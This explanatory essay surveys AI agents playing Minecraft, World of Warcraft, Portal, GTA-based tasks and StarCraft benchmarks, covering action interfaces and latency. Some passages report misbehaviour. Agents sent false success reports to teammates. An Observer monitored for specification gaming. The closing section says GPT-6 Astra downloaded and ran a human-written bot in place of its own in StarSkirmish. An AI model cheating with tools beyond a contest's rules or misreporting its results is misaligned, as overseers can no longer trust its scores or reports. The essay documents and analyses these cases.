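An agent that can program may be able to write a missing command, such as Lumine's track_quest(), for itself. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (October 2026) of Google DeepMind describe four agents, all running on that model, that killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents played by writing 2,783 short JavaScript programs over 27 hours and 14 minutes, without seeing the screen or pressing a key. About 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the characters died 605 times. The paper puts the cost at about $520, or twice that at the model's standard price.

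Killing the dragon had been a goal since at least 2022, when MineDojo, a *Minecraft* research platform, listed doing so from an empty-handed start as one of its moonshot goals. Dreamer, an agent that learned the game from scratch, later needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. In Scientific American's coverage of that work, the AI researcher Jeff Clune called the dragon an even bigger target.

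To reach the dragon, players first make tools in the Overworld, where the game starts. They then need ender pearls and blaze powder, which comes from monsters in a second dimension, the Nether. They craft these into Eyes of Ender, which lead to an underground stronghold and open its portal to a third dimension, the End. Ten crystals there heal the dragon until players destroy them.

### How a program plays Minecraft

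Each agent controlled one character through Mineflayer, an open-source library for writing *Minecraft* bots. A program that uses Mineflayer can read the character's position, health, inventory and surroundings. It can also order basic actions, such as digging or placing a block, crafting an item or attacking a creature. A plugin finds walkable routes. In simplified form, a program for mining iron might look like this:

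```
let ore = bot.findBlock({ matching: ironOre, maxDistance: 16 })
while (ore) {
  await bot.pathfinder.goto(nextTo(ore))
  await bot.dig(ore)
  ore = bot.findBlock({ matching: ironOre, maxDistance: 16 })
}
```

The program finds a block of iron ore within 16 blocks of the character, walks the character to it, digs it out, and repeats this until none is left. The harness waits until the program finishes or reaches a time limit, which is 60 seconds unless the agent chooses another. It then returns text, including the program's logs and any error message. The agent reads the text and writes the next program.

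The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, or 670 game steps. One answer from GROW, the *Minecraft* agent that learned to press keys, covers four game steps. Like Lumine, the agents had to recover from frequent mistakes. When a program failed, the agent usually lost a little time and got an error message it could learn from.

*Minecraft* kept running while the agents thought. Programs ran for an average of 56 seconds, with 85 seconds between them, so each character had a program running about 40% of the time. Characters died about once every eleven minutes, mostly because of monsters. The paper doesn't break the deaths down by whether a program was running, so it's unclear how much the slow thinking contributed.

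### Finding the stronghold

Mineflayer has no command for finding a stronghold. Players usually throw an Eye of Ender, which flies a short way towards the nearest stronghold, and follow it. An agent with the player name janesick worked out the location from two throws instead.

Its program threw an eye, recorded the eye's position every 50 milliseconds for up to 4.5 seconds, and calculated the direction of flight. The agent did this in two places, which gave it two lines on the map. If the throws start at (x₁, z₁) and (x₂, z₂), and the eyes fly in the directions (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the lines cross where

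(x₁, z₁) + t₁(a₁, b₁) = (x₂, z₂) + t₂(a₂, b₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the distances from each throw to the crossing, in blocks, and each block is one meter wide. Solving for the first distance gives

t₁ = [a₂(z₂ − z₁) − b₂(x₂ − x₁)] / (a₂b₁ − a₁b₂)

The program used this formula only if the denominator was clearly different from zero. The denominator is zero when the lines are parallel. When they are nearly parallel, a tiny error in either line's direction moves the crossing a long way.

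One throw started at (17.5, −164.5), and its eye flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). For this throw, the distance t₁ came to about 1,280 meters, which put the crossing at (432, −1376). The portal room was actually at (463, −1406), so the error was

√(31² + 30²) ≈ 43 meters

Some of this error may not come from the program, because the eyes fly towards the stronghold, and the portal is in only one of its rooms.

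The program needed only two things from the library, a command to use an item and a way to read an object's position, and did the rest with arithmetic. An agent that had to choose one command per turn could not have recorded the flight, because the eye would have landed while the agent was still choosing its next move. Somebody could have given that agent a locate_stronghold() command, but only by foreseeing that it would need one, whereas the agents with a programming language could add the command when they needed it.

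### Commands the agents wrote for themselves

The agents could also save data and code for later programs in JavaScript's global object, which the programs shared. They saved 146 pieces this way, including 42 helper functions. Some helpers counted items or walked for a set time, and one ran in the background to keep a character afloat in water. Each helper works as a new composite action, since a later program can run the whole routine with one call.

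Nineteen minutes into the run, the agent gyldenia warned its teammates about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper with the fix appears in 655 programs, and all four agents used it.

Another helper solved a problem with the time limit. When a program ran too long, the harness stopped waiting for it, but the code could keep running, so an old program and a new one could both steer the same character. The agents' solution was a counter that made leftover code stop itself. A simple version would look like this:

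```
const myNumber = ++global.counter
while (global.counter === myNumber && !finished()) {
  nextStep()
}
```

Every new program raises the counter by one. Any older loop still running then stops because its number no longer matches. More than half of the programs refer to the agents' own version of this counter. The agents had added a missing stopping condition, in the terms Sutton and colleagues used for options.

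A designer who gives an agent a fixed list of commands can build such conditions into them. *MineCEraft* (2026), which tests language models on construction tasks, uses a list of commands built on Mineflayer. One of them, digDown, stops if it reaches lava, water or a drop of four blocks or more. The iron-mining program above has no such check, so it could dig out a block with lava behind it. An agent that writes its own programs has to add these checks itself, either by anticipating the danger or after dying from it.

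Programs can also send messages that turn out to be false. The agents talked to each other through the game's chat, and a program could contain a message to send at the end. One of auratian's programs reported a success that hadn't happened, and two minutes later the agent retracted the message, attributing it to "an unguarded script branch". One second after burning to death, janesick reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. Its teammate gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

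Saving programs as skills in *Minecraft* goes back to Voyager, a 2023 agent built with GPT-4. Voyager wrote Mineflayer programs, added them to a growing library of skills, and followed an automatic curriculum that gave it new tasks. Researchers had already used language models to write control programs for robots. In NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*, Jim Fan, who worked on Voyager, described agents as models that act, see the consequences and improve themselves.

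The Gemini agents had no curriculum and started with an empty library, although their general instructions were to build reusable tools and record lessons for the team. According to Faldor and colleagues, long tasks in earlier work of this kind mostly ended with items such as diamond tools. The Gemini agents went much further, but they also had a newer model, three teammates each and a full set of software tools, so their use of programs can't explain all of the improvement.

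The action vocabulary wasn't the main obstacle in the last half of the run, either. The agents opened the portal after a little over 13 hours and then spent nearly 14 in the End, where the dragon killed them 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon and worked out how to reach them. An agent could stack dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punch the crystal on top and dig its way back down. Mineflayer had offered these basic actions from the start. With this plan, the agents destroyed all ten crystals in less than five hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

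### Two other dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects that also reported killing the dragon in 2026. In one, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 used 37 high-level *Minecraft* tools. In the other, a planner worked with a separate model that chose actions. That project's title, *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent*, suggests that GPT-6 Astra did the planning and that Jev, the model that picked goals in *Pokémon Red*, chose the actions.

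| Run | What the model could do | Difficulty | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Write any Mineflayer program | Easy | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Call 37 high-level tools | Normal | 1 |
| Planner with action-selection model | Plan, then select actions | Peaceful | – |

The planner's run is the hardest to compare with the others. It was played on Peaceful difficulty, where ordinary monsters don't appear, so the agent faced much less danger. Blazes, which provide blaze powder, don't appear either, so the run presumably needed some way around that step. It also took place in a fixed world that speedrunners use, so the agent's developers could know in advance where everything was. The Gemini agents started in a random world and had to find the Nether fortress and the stronghold themselves.

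Claude's run is more informative because it shows that an agent can kill the dragon without writing its own programs. The 37 tools covered everything the task required, at least in that world. Claude also played alone and on a setting harder than Easy, so monsters did more damage.

But this doesn't mean that fixed tools work better than programs. The 37 tools may have automated part of the play, as Jev's path-finder did, while the Gemini agents had only the standard library and its path-finding plugin. The models, the number of characters and the difficulty also differed, and any of these could matter more than the action vocabulary.

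Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs are the first AI agents to complete *Minecraft* from start to finish on their own. They also cite a run in which Claude killed the dragon on September 15, so their claim depends on its conditions: only the standard library, no game-specific tools written by people, and no world chosen in advance.

None of the three successes shows how reliable its method is. The Gemini run was the researchers' first, but even an agent that wins only one time in twenty can win on its first try. Strong models can also get stuck in long games. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour *Minecraft* test in which Astra got further than any other AI system, but spent several hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up.

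A better experiment would give one model the 37 tools in some runs and plain Mineflayer in others, with the same difficulty and set of worlds. If every run cost as much as the Gemini one, ten runs with each interface would cost about $10,400 in total. A company that trains such models could afford that, but nobody appears to have run the experiment.

### Seeing through rock

Mineflayer gives an agent information as well as actions. It returns exact data on the blocks and creatures around a character, including blocks behind solid rock. About 17,000 blocks lie within 16 blocks of a character, but a person who digs a narrow tunnel 16 blocks long sees only the hundred or so that line the tunnel. The findBlock call therefore does much of the searching that makes mining slow for people.

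The agents could also read the dragon's health and a number for its current behavior phase. They used these values to write rules for the fight, such as approaching the dragon only when it is perched. A human player can see a health bar and watch how the dragon moves, but the game never displays the phase number.

Agents that receive exact game data avoid many of the mistakes that limit agents playing from the screen. A Mineflayer program receives a tree's coordinates, so it can't confuse the tree with the background. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from images with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

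Because of this, we can't tell from the Gemini run how much of the success came from acting through code and how much came from better information. One way to find out would be to hide every block and creature outside the character's line of sight, along with the dragon's internal data, and leave the commands unchanged. If the agents still won in about the same time, the extra information can't have mattered much.

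Gemini 4 Argon had help with actions, route-finding and exact data, and it had also learned a great deal about both *Minecraft* and Mineflayer from its training data. The run is therefore good evidence that a model can turn such knowledge into working programs over a whole day, but it provides little evidence of how the same agents would do in an unfamiliar game with an unfamiliar library.

### World of Warcraft without a screen

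GPT-6 Astra had even less ready-made help when it played *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model completed the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. Astra was "blind" in that it received no images, but it had access to far more information than an ordinary player.

In an online game, a central server constantly exchanges messages with a program on each player's computer, called the client. The normal client turns the server's messages into pictures. Astra used agent-wow, an open-source replacement for the client that passes the data to the model. It connected to a private server running AzerothCore, open-source software that reproduces a 2010 version of World of Warcraft.

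*GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026) describes how Astra built most of its own harness after a single prompt. The agent-wow software contains no routines for fighting, finding a path or completing quests. Astra chose 28 types of server message to follow and wrote a Python program that combined them into a constantly updated model of the world. If a wild boar ran towards the character, for example, the program received the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health.

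For the quests, Astra read the server's database files, which list what each quest requires, which quests must come first and where the relevant characters appear. The developer compared this to a player spending hours on a game-guide website, but ordinary players can't open the server's database, and neither could an agent on an official server.

Astra also had to find routes. *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* (林, 2026) reports that the model's tools had no path-finder, so it wrote one in C++. The program loaded AzerothCore's navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces on which characters can walk, and used an existing library called Detour to find a route between two points. A second program, in Python, sent the server the movement messages for that route, so the two programs together worked as a go_to action.

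In a few places, the mesh marked the ground as walkable where there should have been a wall, and Astra walked straight through. The developer called this exploiting a bug, but according to 克雷西, Astra didn't know it was a bug. A program that follows a mesh can't detect a wall that is missing from it. The replacement client may also have left out a check that the normal one performs. If a game relies on the player's own software to stop characters at walls, a replacement without that check lets them walk through.

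Before entering the last cave, Astra visited a trainer to learn new skills and accepted two quests there so that it could do both in one trip. 克雷西 attributes this to Astra's reasoning about the quest data, since the prompt didn't suggest it. Astra may also have learned it from player guides, which people have been writing since 2004 and many of which were probably in its training data. The starting area is also designed for beginners. The developer plans harder tests, in which one agent tries to reach level 80 alone and 25 agents try to complete one of the game's most difficult group challenges.

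### What the programs could not do

Giving a game program full access to a computer is risky, so the *Minecraft* researchers limited what theirs could do. A program could load the installed Mineflayer packages and the standard modules of Node.js, the software that runs it, but it couldn't start other processes or write files. The researchers also disabled *Minecraft*'s cheat commands, which can, for example, give a player items or place blocks instantly, and no program used a server command.

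These limits applied to the programs that played the game, but each agent ran on its own cloud machine with the usual tools for software work, including file editing, a command shell, and web search. Faldor and colleagues report that no program made a network request and that the agents never mentioned a web source in their chat. This is only indirect evidence about what the agents looked up outside their game programs.

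The restrictions protect the computer and keep agents from cheating with server commands, but they don't limit which ordinary moves an agent can make. To forbid attacks on villagers, for instance, a developer would need to add another check. This check would probably be easier to write for Mineflayer than for a mouse, because Mineflayer's attack function receives its target as an argument. The check should run on the game server, though, because a program could bypass one placed in the bot's functions. Each program receives the object that contains those functions, and JavaScript code can often replace such functions with its own.

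A fifth agent, called the Observer, followed the run without playing. It compared the players' claims with the records and looked for invented results and *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets the stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. It could intervene only if part of the environment, such as a tool, broke. The Observer found no specification gaming, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs. The human review matters because the Observer ran on the same model as the players and might have shared their blind spots. Researchers could also watch live and stop the run at any time.

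The agents sometimes left the End by jumping into the void below the island, which may look like exploiting the game's rules. The way home opens only when the dragon is dead, but a player who dies in the void reappears at their bed in the Overworld. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four agents jumped within six minutes of each other because the dragon had got stuck. With nobody left in the End, the game unloaded that dimension, which reset the dragon.

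Human players use the same shortcut to get home, and the agents' instructions allowed any means within the rules of survival mode. The instructions also prohibited exploiting flaws in the environment, and a stuck dragon is arguably a flaw. But the reset only restored a fight that had stopped working, so it seems reasonable that the Observer didn't flag it. Checking each move separately would not have revealed the plan, because each agent only walked off an edge. The same was true when Claude decided to let its team faint in *Pokémon Red*. But an overseer could read the plan in the agents' notes, which listed leaving the End as the way to reset a stuck dragon. The total of 605 deaths includes these, so not every death was a mistake.

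### When a command is missing

A program can combine the library's functions freely, but it can't use a function that doesn't exist. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing commands matter in desktop software. Agents were given 440 tasks in 18 applications, such as renaming audio tracks or editing slides. Some agents worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, while others used a command line with a set of commands prepared for each application. Both groups had the same goals, starting files and automatic checks of the result.

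The best screen agent, running on GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent completed 48.2%, although it ran on the newer GPT-5.5. The gap was much larger when the same model used both interfaces.

| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The software around the models also differed between the two interfaces, but the commands were the main problem. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. The researchers attributed 93.8% of 80 failed command-line attempts to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. Among failed screen attempts, the most common problem was failing to carry out the steps of a task correctly, followed by failing to find the right control.

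Zhou and colleagues then added the missing commands, and the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent. They used the automatic checks to decide what to add, so the commands fitted the test unusually well. The 69.3% is therefore an upper limit on what better coverage could achieve here, and a developer who doesn't know the tasks in advance would probably get less. Still, a 21-point gain with the same model is strong evidence that missing commands had held the agent back.

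Commands worked best where the application's data had a clear structure. In Godot, a program for making games, the GPT-5.5 agent completed every task, compared with 84.2% for the best screen agents. In a web browser, it completed 35.3%, compared with 88.2%. Overall, it took about three minutes per task, while the best screen agent took more than seven and a half.

When a person creates an object through a menu, the application often gives it a default name and settings. A command-line agent may have to supply these itself, and it can fail a task by guessing the wrong name for an otherwise correct object.

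The desktop agents had less freedom than the ones in *Minecraft*. They could use a shell to find and run the prepared commands, but the rules forbade them from editing a file directly or writing a program to do what the commands couldn't. Their interface was closer to Claude's 37 *Minecraft* tools than to free programming. When gyldenia found that Mineflayer's crafting function didn't work as expected, the Gemini agents could write a replacement and use it for the rest of the run. A desktop agent with a faulty command had to find another prepared command that did the same job, or fail the task.

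## Games that keep running while the model thinks

In *Minecraft*, the Gemini agents had a program running only about 40% of the time. For the rest, their characters waited while the model thought. Waiting hurts performance much more in some games than in others, and the effect also depends on how long each action lasts. A model that needs ten seconds per decision is useless in a fight if it can only tap a key, but it can still command an army that needs one order a minute.

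### How long an action has to last

Let T be the time a model takes to decide and d the time its action lasts. If the model starts thinking about the next action only when the last one has finished, its actions fill a share of the game equal to

d / (T + d)

With T = 10 seconds, this gives:

| Action | Length | Share of the game it fills | Decisions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a key | 0.1 seconds | 1% | 5.9 |
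| Hold a key | 1 second | 9% | 5.5 |
| Order an army to attack | 60 seconds | 86% | 0.9 |

In a 30-second fight, the first model makes two taps. If the model can think while its last action is still running, the share of time it spends acting rises to d / T, where d is how long an action lasts and T is how long a decision takes. The share reaches 100% once actions last at least as long as decisions, so an army given 60-second orders is never idle.

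Long actions, however, make the model rely on older information. If the model thinks for T seconds and then acts for d seconds, its view of the game is T seconds old when the action starts and T + d seconds old when it ends. If it holds down W for a minute based on an old screenshot, its character will probably end up against a wall. An attack order works better because the game's own code steers the units, which shoot at enemies they meet on the way. A long action is therefore safe in a changing situation only if something other than the model can react while the action runs.

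Developers can also reduce T, as Lumine did with a specially trained model. With a large general-purpose model, the practical choices are to pause the game or to lengthen the actions.

### Raw controls in 2025

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, three of them secret, that kept running while the models thought. The models saw only the screen and a basic description of the goals and controls. They could tap a key for a tenth of a second, send a sequence of taps, or hold a key for a chosen time. Their actions often came too late for the situation they were meant for.

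The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. They completed 1.6% of an easier version that has only three of the games and pauses them while the model thinks. The difference comes entirely from averaging over fewer games. In both versions, each model reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, which averages to 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three. Pausing did get GPT-4o to the same checkpoint, which it had missed in real time, and Zhang and colleagues found larger improvements when they measured progress by hand on a finer scale.

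Slow answers were therefore only part of the problem. In a *Zelda* game, every model noticed that the exit from the first room was at the bottom of the screen, but then kept pressing "down" regardless of where the character was standing. In a practice game, the two best models, Claude and Gemini, clicked on all ten targets, but when they had to drag ten circles along a path, Claude managed one and Gemini none. One of the researchers completed the practice games through the same interface, so the controls were usable.

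### Keys with a hold time

Current models do far better with raw controls, and whether the game pauses while they think now matters much more. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) breaks missions from the crime game *Grand Theft Auto V* into 150 short tasks, such as driving to a destination or shaking off the police. Of these, 103 take place in a 3D city that the researchers rebuilt with browser software, not in the original game. The other 47 are shooting tasks on still images from the original.

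One answer from the model might look like this:

```
{"keys": [{"key": "w", "duration_seconds": 0.8},
          {"key": "a", "duration_seconds": 0.2}],
 "mouse": {"move": {"dx": -90, "dy": 0}}}
```

The executor first moves the mouse 90 pixels to the left, which turns the view. It then presses W and A together and releases A after 0.2 seconds and W after 0.8. The model can use 17 keys, the two mouse buttons and the scroll wheel, and can hold each key for up to one second. It can't schedule a key to go down halfway through the action. If the next answer includes a key that is still down, the key stays down, so in paused play a model can drive at full throttle indefinitely. The executor rejects any answer with an unknown field, a repeated key or a movement that is too large.

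The researchers tested two types of agent with this vocabulary. The simpler agent receives its goal as text, writes its actions as JSON, and sees at most the last ten screenshots with its own replies. The other agent runs in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and sends its actions through a tool call. Its goal appears only as writing in the first screenshot, as it would for a player. Codex summarizes the agent's history instead of dropping the oldest part.

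| Tasks completed (%) | Simple agent | Codex agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.4 | 70.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.8 | 38.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.2 | 34.2 |

Three experienced human players averaged 89.8%. All six models did better in Codex, even though the goal was harder to find there, presumably because they remembered which doors and routes they had already tried. But summarizing the history sometimes introduced errors. Kimi K3 correctly identified a rooftop as its goal, then replaced it with a driving goal after its history was summarized.

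All of these runs used paused play, but the models still had trouble with anything that needed continuous steering. Astra with Codex completed every walking task but only 8% of the flying tasks and 25% of the police chases, while the human players completed 46% and 81%. Chen and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each of the simple agents' runs. Of those they could identify and classify, 63% were in the direction, size or length of an action, or in failing to adjust as things moved. A vocabulary with a follow(car) action would pass those decisions to the executor.

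The researchers then let the city keep running while GPT-6.1 Sol thought. The second-to-last row combines three kinds of task, and its unpaused figure can be calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex | Number | Paused (%) | Unpaused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| Indoors | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing | 5 | 93 | 93 |
| Following a target | 6 | 83 | 0 |
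| Stopping a target | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Escaping the police | 16 | 19 | 0 |
| Driving, water and flying | 39 | 65 | 32 |
| All | 103 | 62.1 | 39.8 |

The timing data explain most of this. When the game paused while Sol thought, Sol made a decision every 0.9 seconds of game time. Without the pause, a task took 448 seconds on average and Sol made 32 decisions, one every 14 seconds. Each action still lasted about 0.9 seconds, so actions took up about 6% of the game time, and Sol spent the other 13 seconds of each cycle thinking.

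In the police chases, Sol is captured after three seconds in the pursuers' view, and a single thought can last several times that long. A following task fails when the target gets more than 20 meters away on foot or 200 meters away in a car. Someone walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 20 meters in about 13 seconds, and a car at 15 meters per second covers nearly 200 meters in the same time. When the task is to walk to a fixed place, slow thinking only makes it take longer. This is a cleaner test of the effect of slow answers than GameWorld-RT, because the models can't restart a failed task.

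Chen and colleagues also changed the longest permitted hold, but only with the pause on. Sol completed 66.3% of the tasks with a limit of half a second, 62.1% with one second and 60.5% with two. Shorter actions gave it more chances to look, especially when it had to follow or stop a target. The shorter actions also doubled the number of decisions and raised the input from 4.3 million to 11.2 million tokens per task. Sol could also have chosen short actions under the two-second limit, but two thirds of its actions lasted more than a second, so it isn't good at judging how long an action should be.

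I expect the order would reverse if the game didn't pause, at least for driving down a long road, because a half-second limit would create twice as many 13-second gaps. Longer holds wouldn't help in the chases, because the input stays the same whatever the police do.

### Portal, two seconds at a time

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game in which the player gets through rooms by opening pairs of linked holes in walls and floors. A hobbyist known as CozyBlaze connected the model to the game. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model finishes Valve's Portal on its own* reports that the model had no walkthrough or scripted help and pressed the buttons through tool calls. Astra therefore had to walk, aim and jump by itself.

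When GPT-6 Astra played Portal, the game stayed paused until the model sent a sequence of inputs, ran the sequence, and paused again, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Astra received screenshots and its character's position, which is more than a human player gets. The run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571 at the standard price, though CozyBlaze's subscription covered it.

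Astra played about two hours of the game over 24 hours, an average of 2.2 seconds of play and 26 seconds of real time per call. If the game had kept running, Astra's inputs would have filled about 8% of that time, close to Sol's share in the unpaused city. Many of *Portal*'s puzzles could still be solved at that pace, because nothing happens until the player moves. But it would be too slow for the gun turrets, and the last fight has a countdown of a few minutes, which leaves time for perhaps a dozen calls.

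Still, a year and a half earlier, the best models had failed to reach the first checkpoint of *Doom II*, another first-person game, even with the game paused while they thought. CozyBlaze warns against treating the run as a benchmark, and Astra's training data probably included plenty of *Portal* guides. The technology site tbreak says the model used OpenAI's newer system for managing its context, which let it keep information over thousands of decisions. Given enough time, a current model can turn pictures into precise inputs well enough to finish a game like *Portal*, but it can't yet do so at the speed the game was designed for.

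### StarCraft at twelve actions a minute

*StarCraft: Brood War*, a 1998 strategy game, has no turns. Two players gather minerals, put up buildings, train armies and attack each other at the same time. Human professionals take several hundred actions per minute, although many are repeated clicks.

For Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, AI systems played 171 matches in September 2026. Swerdlow had built a version of the game that people can play only through AI agents, and wanted to find out how far the agents would get alone. They control units and buildings by sending batches of commands. These are the ten best systems, with the amount of reasoning each was set to use:

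| System | Wins in 18 games | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
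| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra high | 9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |

At 12.6 actions per minute, Astra gave an order about every five seconds. That is enough to run a small base because workers in *StarCraft* keep mining until they receive another order, and soldiers defend themselves. If each action were a single key press, Astra could barely play at that rate. Speed alone didn't win games, since Luna gave almost twice as many orders as the winner but lost half its matches.

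Astra's perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Each system played 18 games, and the total of 171 is exactly enough for 19 systems to play each other once. So Astra beat 18 other AI systems, two of which were Astra with less reasoning. Swerdlow judges that none of them got past beginner level, and that a human beginner could have won every game with a photon rush, an early attack using defensive cannons built next to the enemy's base.

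The agents were weakest at handling their armies. Codex often split its work among several copies of the model, one for the economy, one for producing soldiers and one for commanding them. This raises the number of decisions per minute without making any single decision faster. But the copies hardly communicated, so the commander sent each new soldier into battle alone instead of waiting for the larger army the others were planning. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it planned its attacks much better. *LLM-PySC2*, a research environment for the sequel, *StarCraft II*, also divides the work among agents. It offers models all of the game's hundreds of actions and queries the agents in parallel, so adding more of them doesn't increase the delay.

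### When more thinking hurts

Older models tended to play *Brood War* as if it had turns, and their opponents destroyed them while they thought. Codex exploited this habit by sending one worker across the map to harass the enemy's base. The other model would spend dozens of seconds considering how to respond. The worker did little harm itself, but the delay kept the other model from doing anything else, and a model that takes ten actions per minute misses five orders when it thinks for 30 seconds.

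Thinking longer improves a decision but delays it and leaves time for fewer decisions. In chess by mail, only the improvement would matter. In a real-time game, the best amount of thinking depends on how quickly the situation changes, and a good player would think hard about which army to build and hardly at all about a stray worker. According to Swerdlow, newer models account for this tradeoff better, but some still fail to.

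The win counts in the table are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning effort than they seem. Sol won 13 games with medium reasoning and 11 with extra high, which fits the idea that it thought for too long, but a difference of two wins in 18 games could easily be chance. Astra won more games with extra-high reasoning (18) than with low (14), but a gap of that size would turn up about one time in ten even if the settings were equally good. The effect on pace is much clearer. For both models, extra-high reasoning cut actions per minute by more than half compared with low. It also halved Astra's cost per game and cut Sol's by almost two thirds, probably because the model has to read its context again for each new decision.

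Models are sometimes inactive for reasons other than thinking. Grok 4.6 sent six batches of commands in a 43-minute game and never built a soldier. Its log contains 11,138 tokens of reasoning, which a model writing 50 tokens per second would finish in less than four minutes. Grok apparently wasn't thinking or acting for most of the game. Swerdlow attributes such games to a failure to keep observing and acting. A harness could help by prompting the model whenever something changes.

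### Writing the player in advance

In September, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) introduced StarSkirmish, another benchmark for the same game. The model has one hour to write a C++ program, which then plays the match without any further input from the model.

The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines. It also gets the source code of three demonstration bots, a library that simulates fights and another that analyzes maps. It can compile its bot, play practice games against opponents of different strengths, and read reports of what happened. When the hour is up, the software collects whatever is in the folder, even if the code is half rewritten. The model has no internet access. This is a sensible precaution, since Lane (2026) reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra has tried to get ahead in this game by copying a human-written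 bot.

The bots act through BWAPI, a free C++ interface to the game. It gives them exact data, but by default it hides enemy units that the player couldn't currently see. The game runs at 24 frames per second, and a bot can issue new orders on every frame, or 1,440 times a minute. That is more than a hundred times the rate at which Astra gave orders in Brood War Bench.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) had nine models write five bots each. Every bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of them competitive bots written by people. In the results, published on October 15, GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, at just over a tenth of Astra's cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with average win rates between 37% and 39%.

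Astra's bots won 7% of their games, or about 19 of 270, against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. People have worked on those three programs for far longer than the one hour the models get. Real tournaments are also harder than this one, which uses only three maps and one of the game's three factions. One hour is a tight limit for the models too, and McPheeters plans versions with more time because the best models now benefit from it.

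A bot can deal with the stray worker on the very next frame, provided the model wrote a rule for stray workers. If the opponent does something that no rule covers, the bot will repeat the same mistake until it loses, and the model can't step in. A Brood War Bench agent would react late, but it could try something new. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, lost its army and main base, then flew its last command center towards the far corner of the map (some buildings in *StarCraft* can fly), where it survived for another six minutes.

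Practice games partly make up for this by letting the model discover which rules are missing. The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest opponents predicted its score better than anything else McPheeters looked at. Astra, Sol and Gemini started playing these opponents early, while their bots were still losing to them. With nine models, this doesn't prove that practicing against strong opponents produces good bots, since stronger models may choose to do it more often, and Fable 5.1 scored 37% after practicing almost entirely against weak opponents. Luck also affects the scores, as Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart and Astra's were nine.

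Thinking still takes time in StarSkirmish, but it uses up the hour of preparation instead of the match. In the September version, every model ran at high reasoning in the same harness, and Opus 5.5 tied with Astra. In October, each model ran in its own company's harness at the highest reasoning setting available, and Opus fell behind. Perhaps it spent too much of the hour thinking, but the harness and the scoring also changed, so the results aren't enough to identify the cause.

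Astra scored 100% in Brood War Bench against other language models with the same handicap, and 7% in StarSkirmish against some of the best *StarCraft* programs. Because the opponents were so different, these scores don't show that playing live works better than writing a bot. A match between a StarSkirmish bot and a Brood War Bench agent would be a fairer test, and I think the bot would win. A program that handles the fights, combined with a model that changes the plan every minute or so, might beat both. StarSkirmish doesn't allow this because the model takes no part in the match.

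A finished bot is easier to supervise than a model that sends live orders, because the supervisor can read the bot's code and watch it practice before it plays anyone. A live order takes effect within moments of the model sending it. Pausing the game also gives the supervisor time to check each action, but the game then takes all day.

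## When the available actions reach outside the game

On October 2, 2026, GPT-6 Astra was competing in StarSkirmish with Stardust, one of the strongest *StarCraft* bots ever written by a person, which it had downloaded and was running in place of its own bot. No *StarCraft* command lets a player download and run another bot, but Astra was working on a computer with software tools that let it do more than the contest required.

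### The copied StarCraft bot

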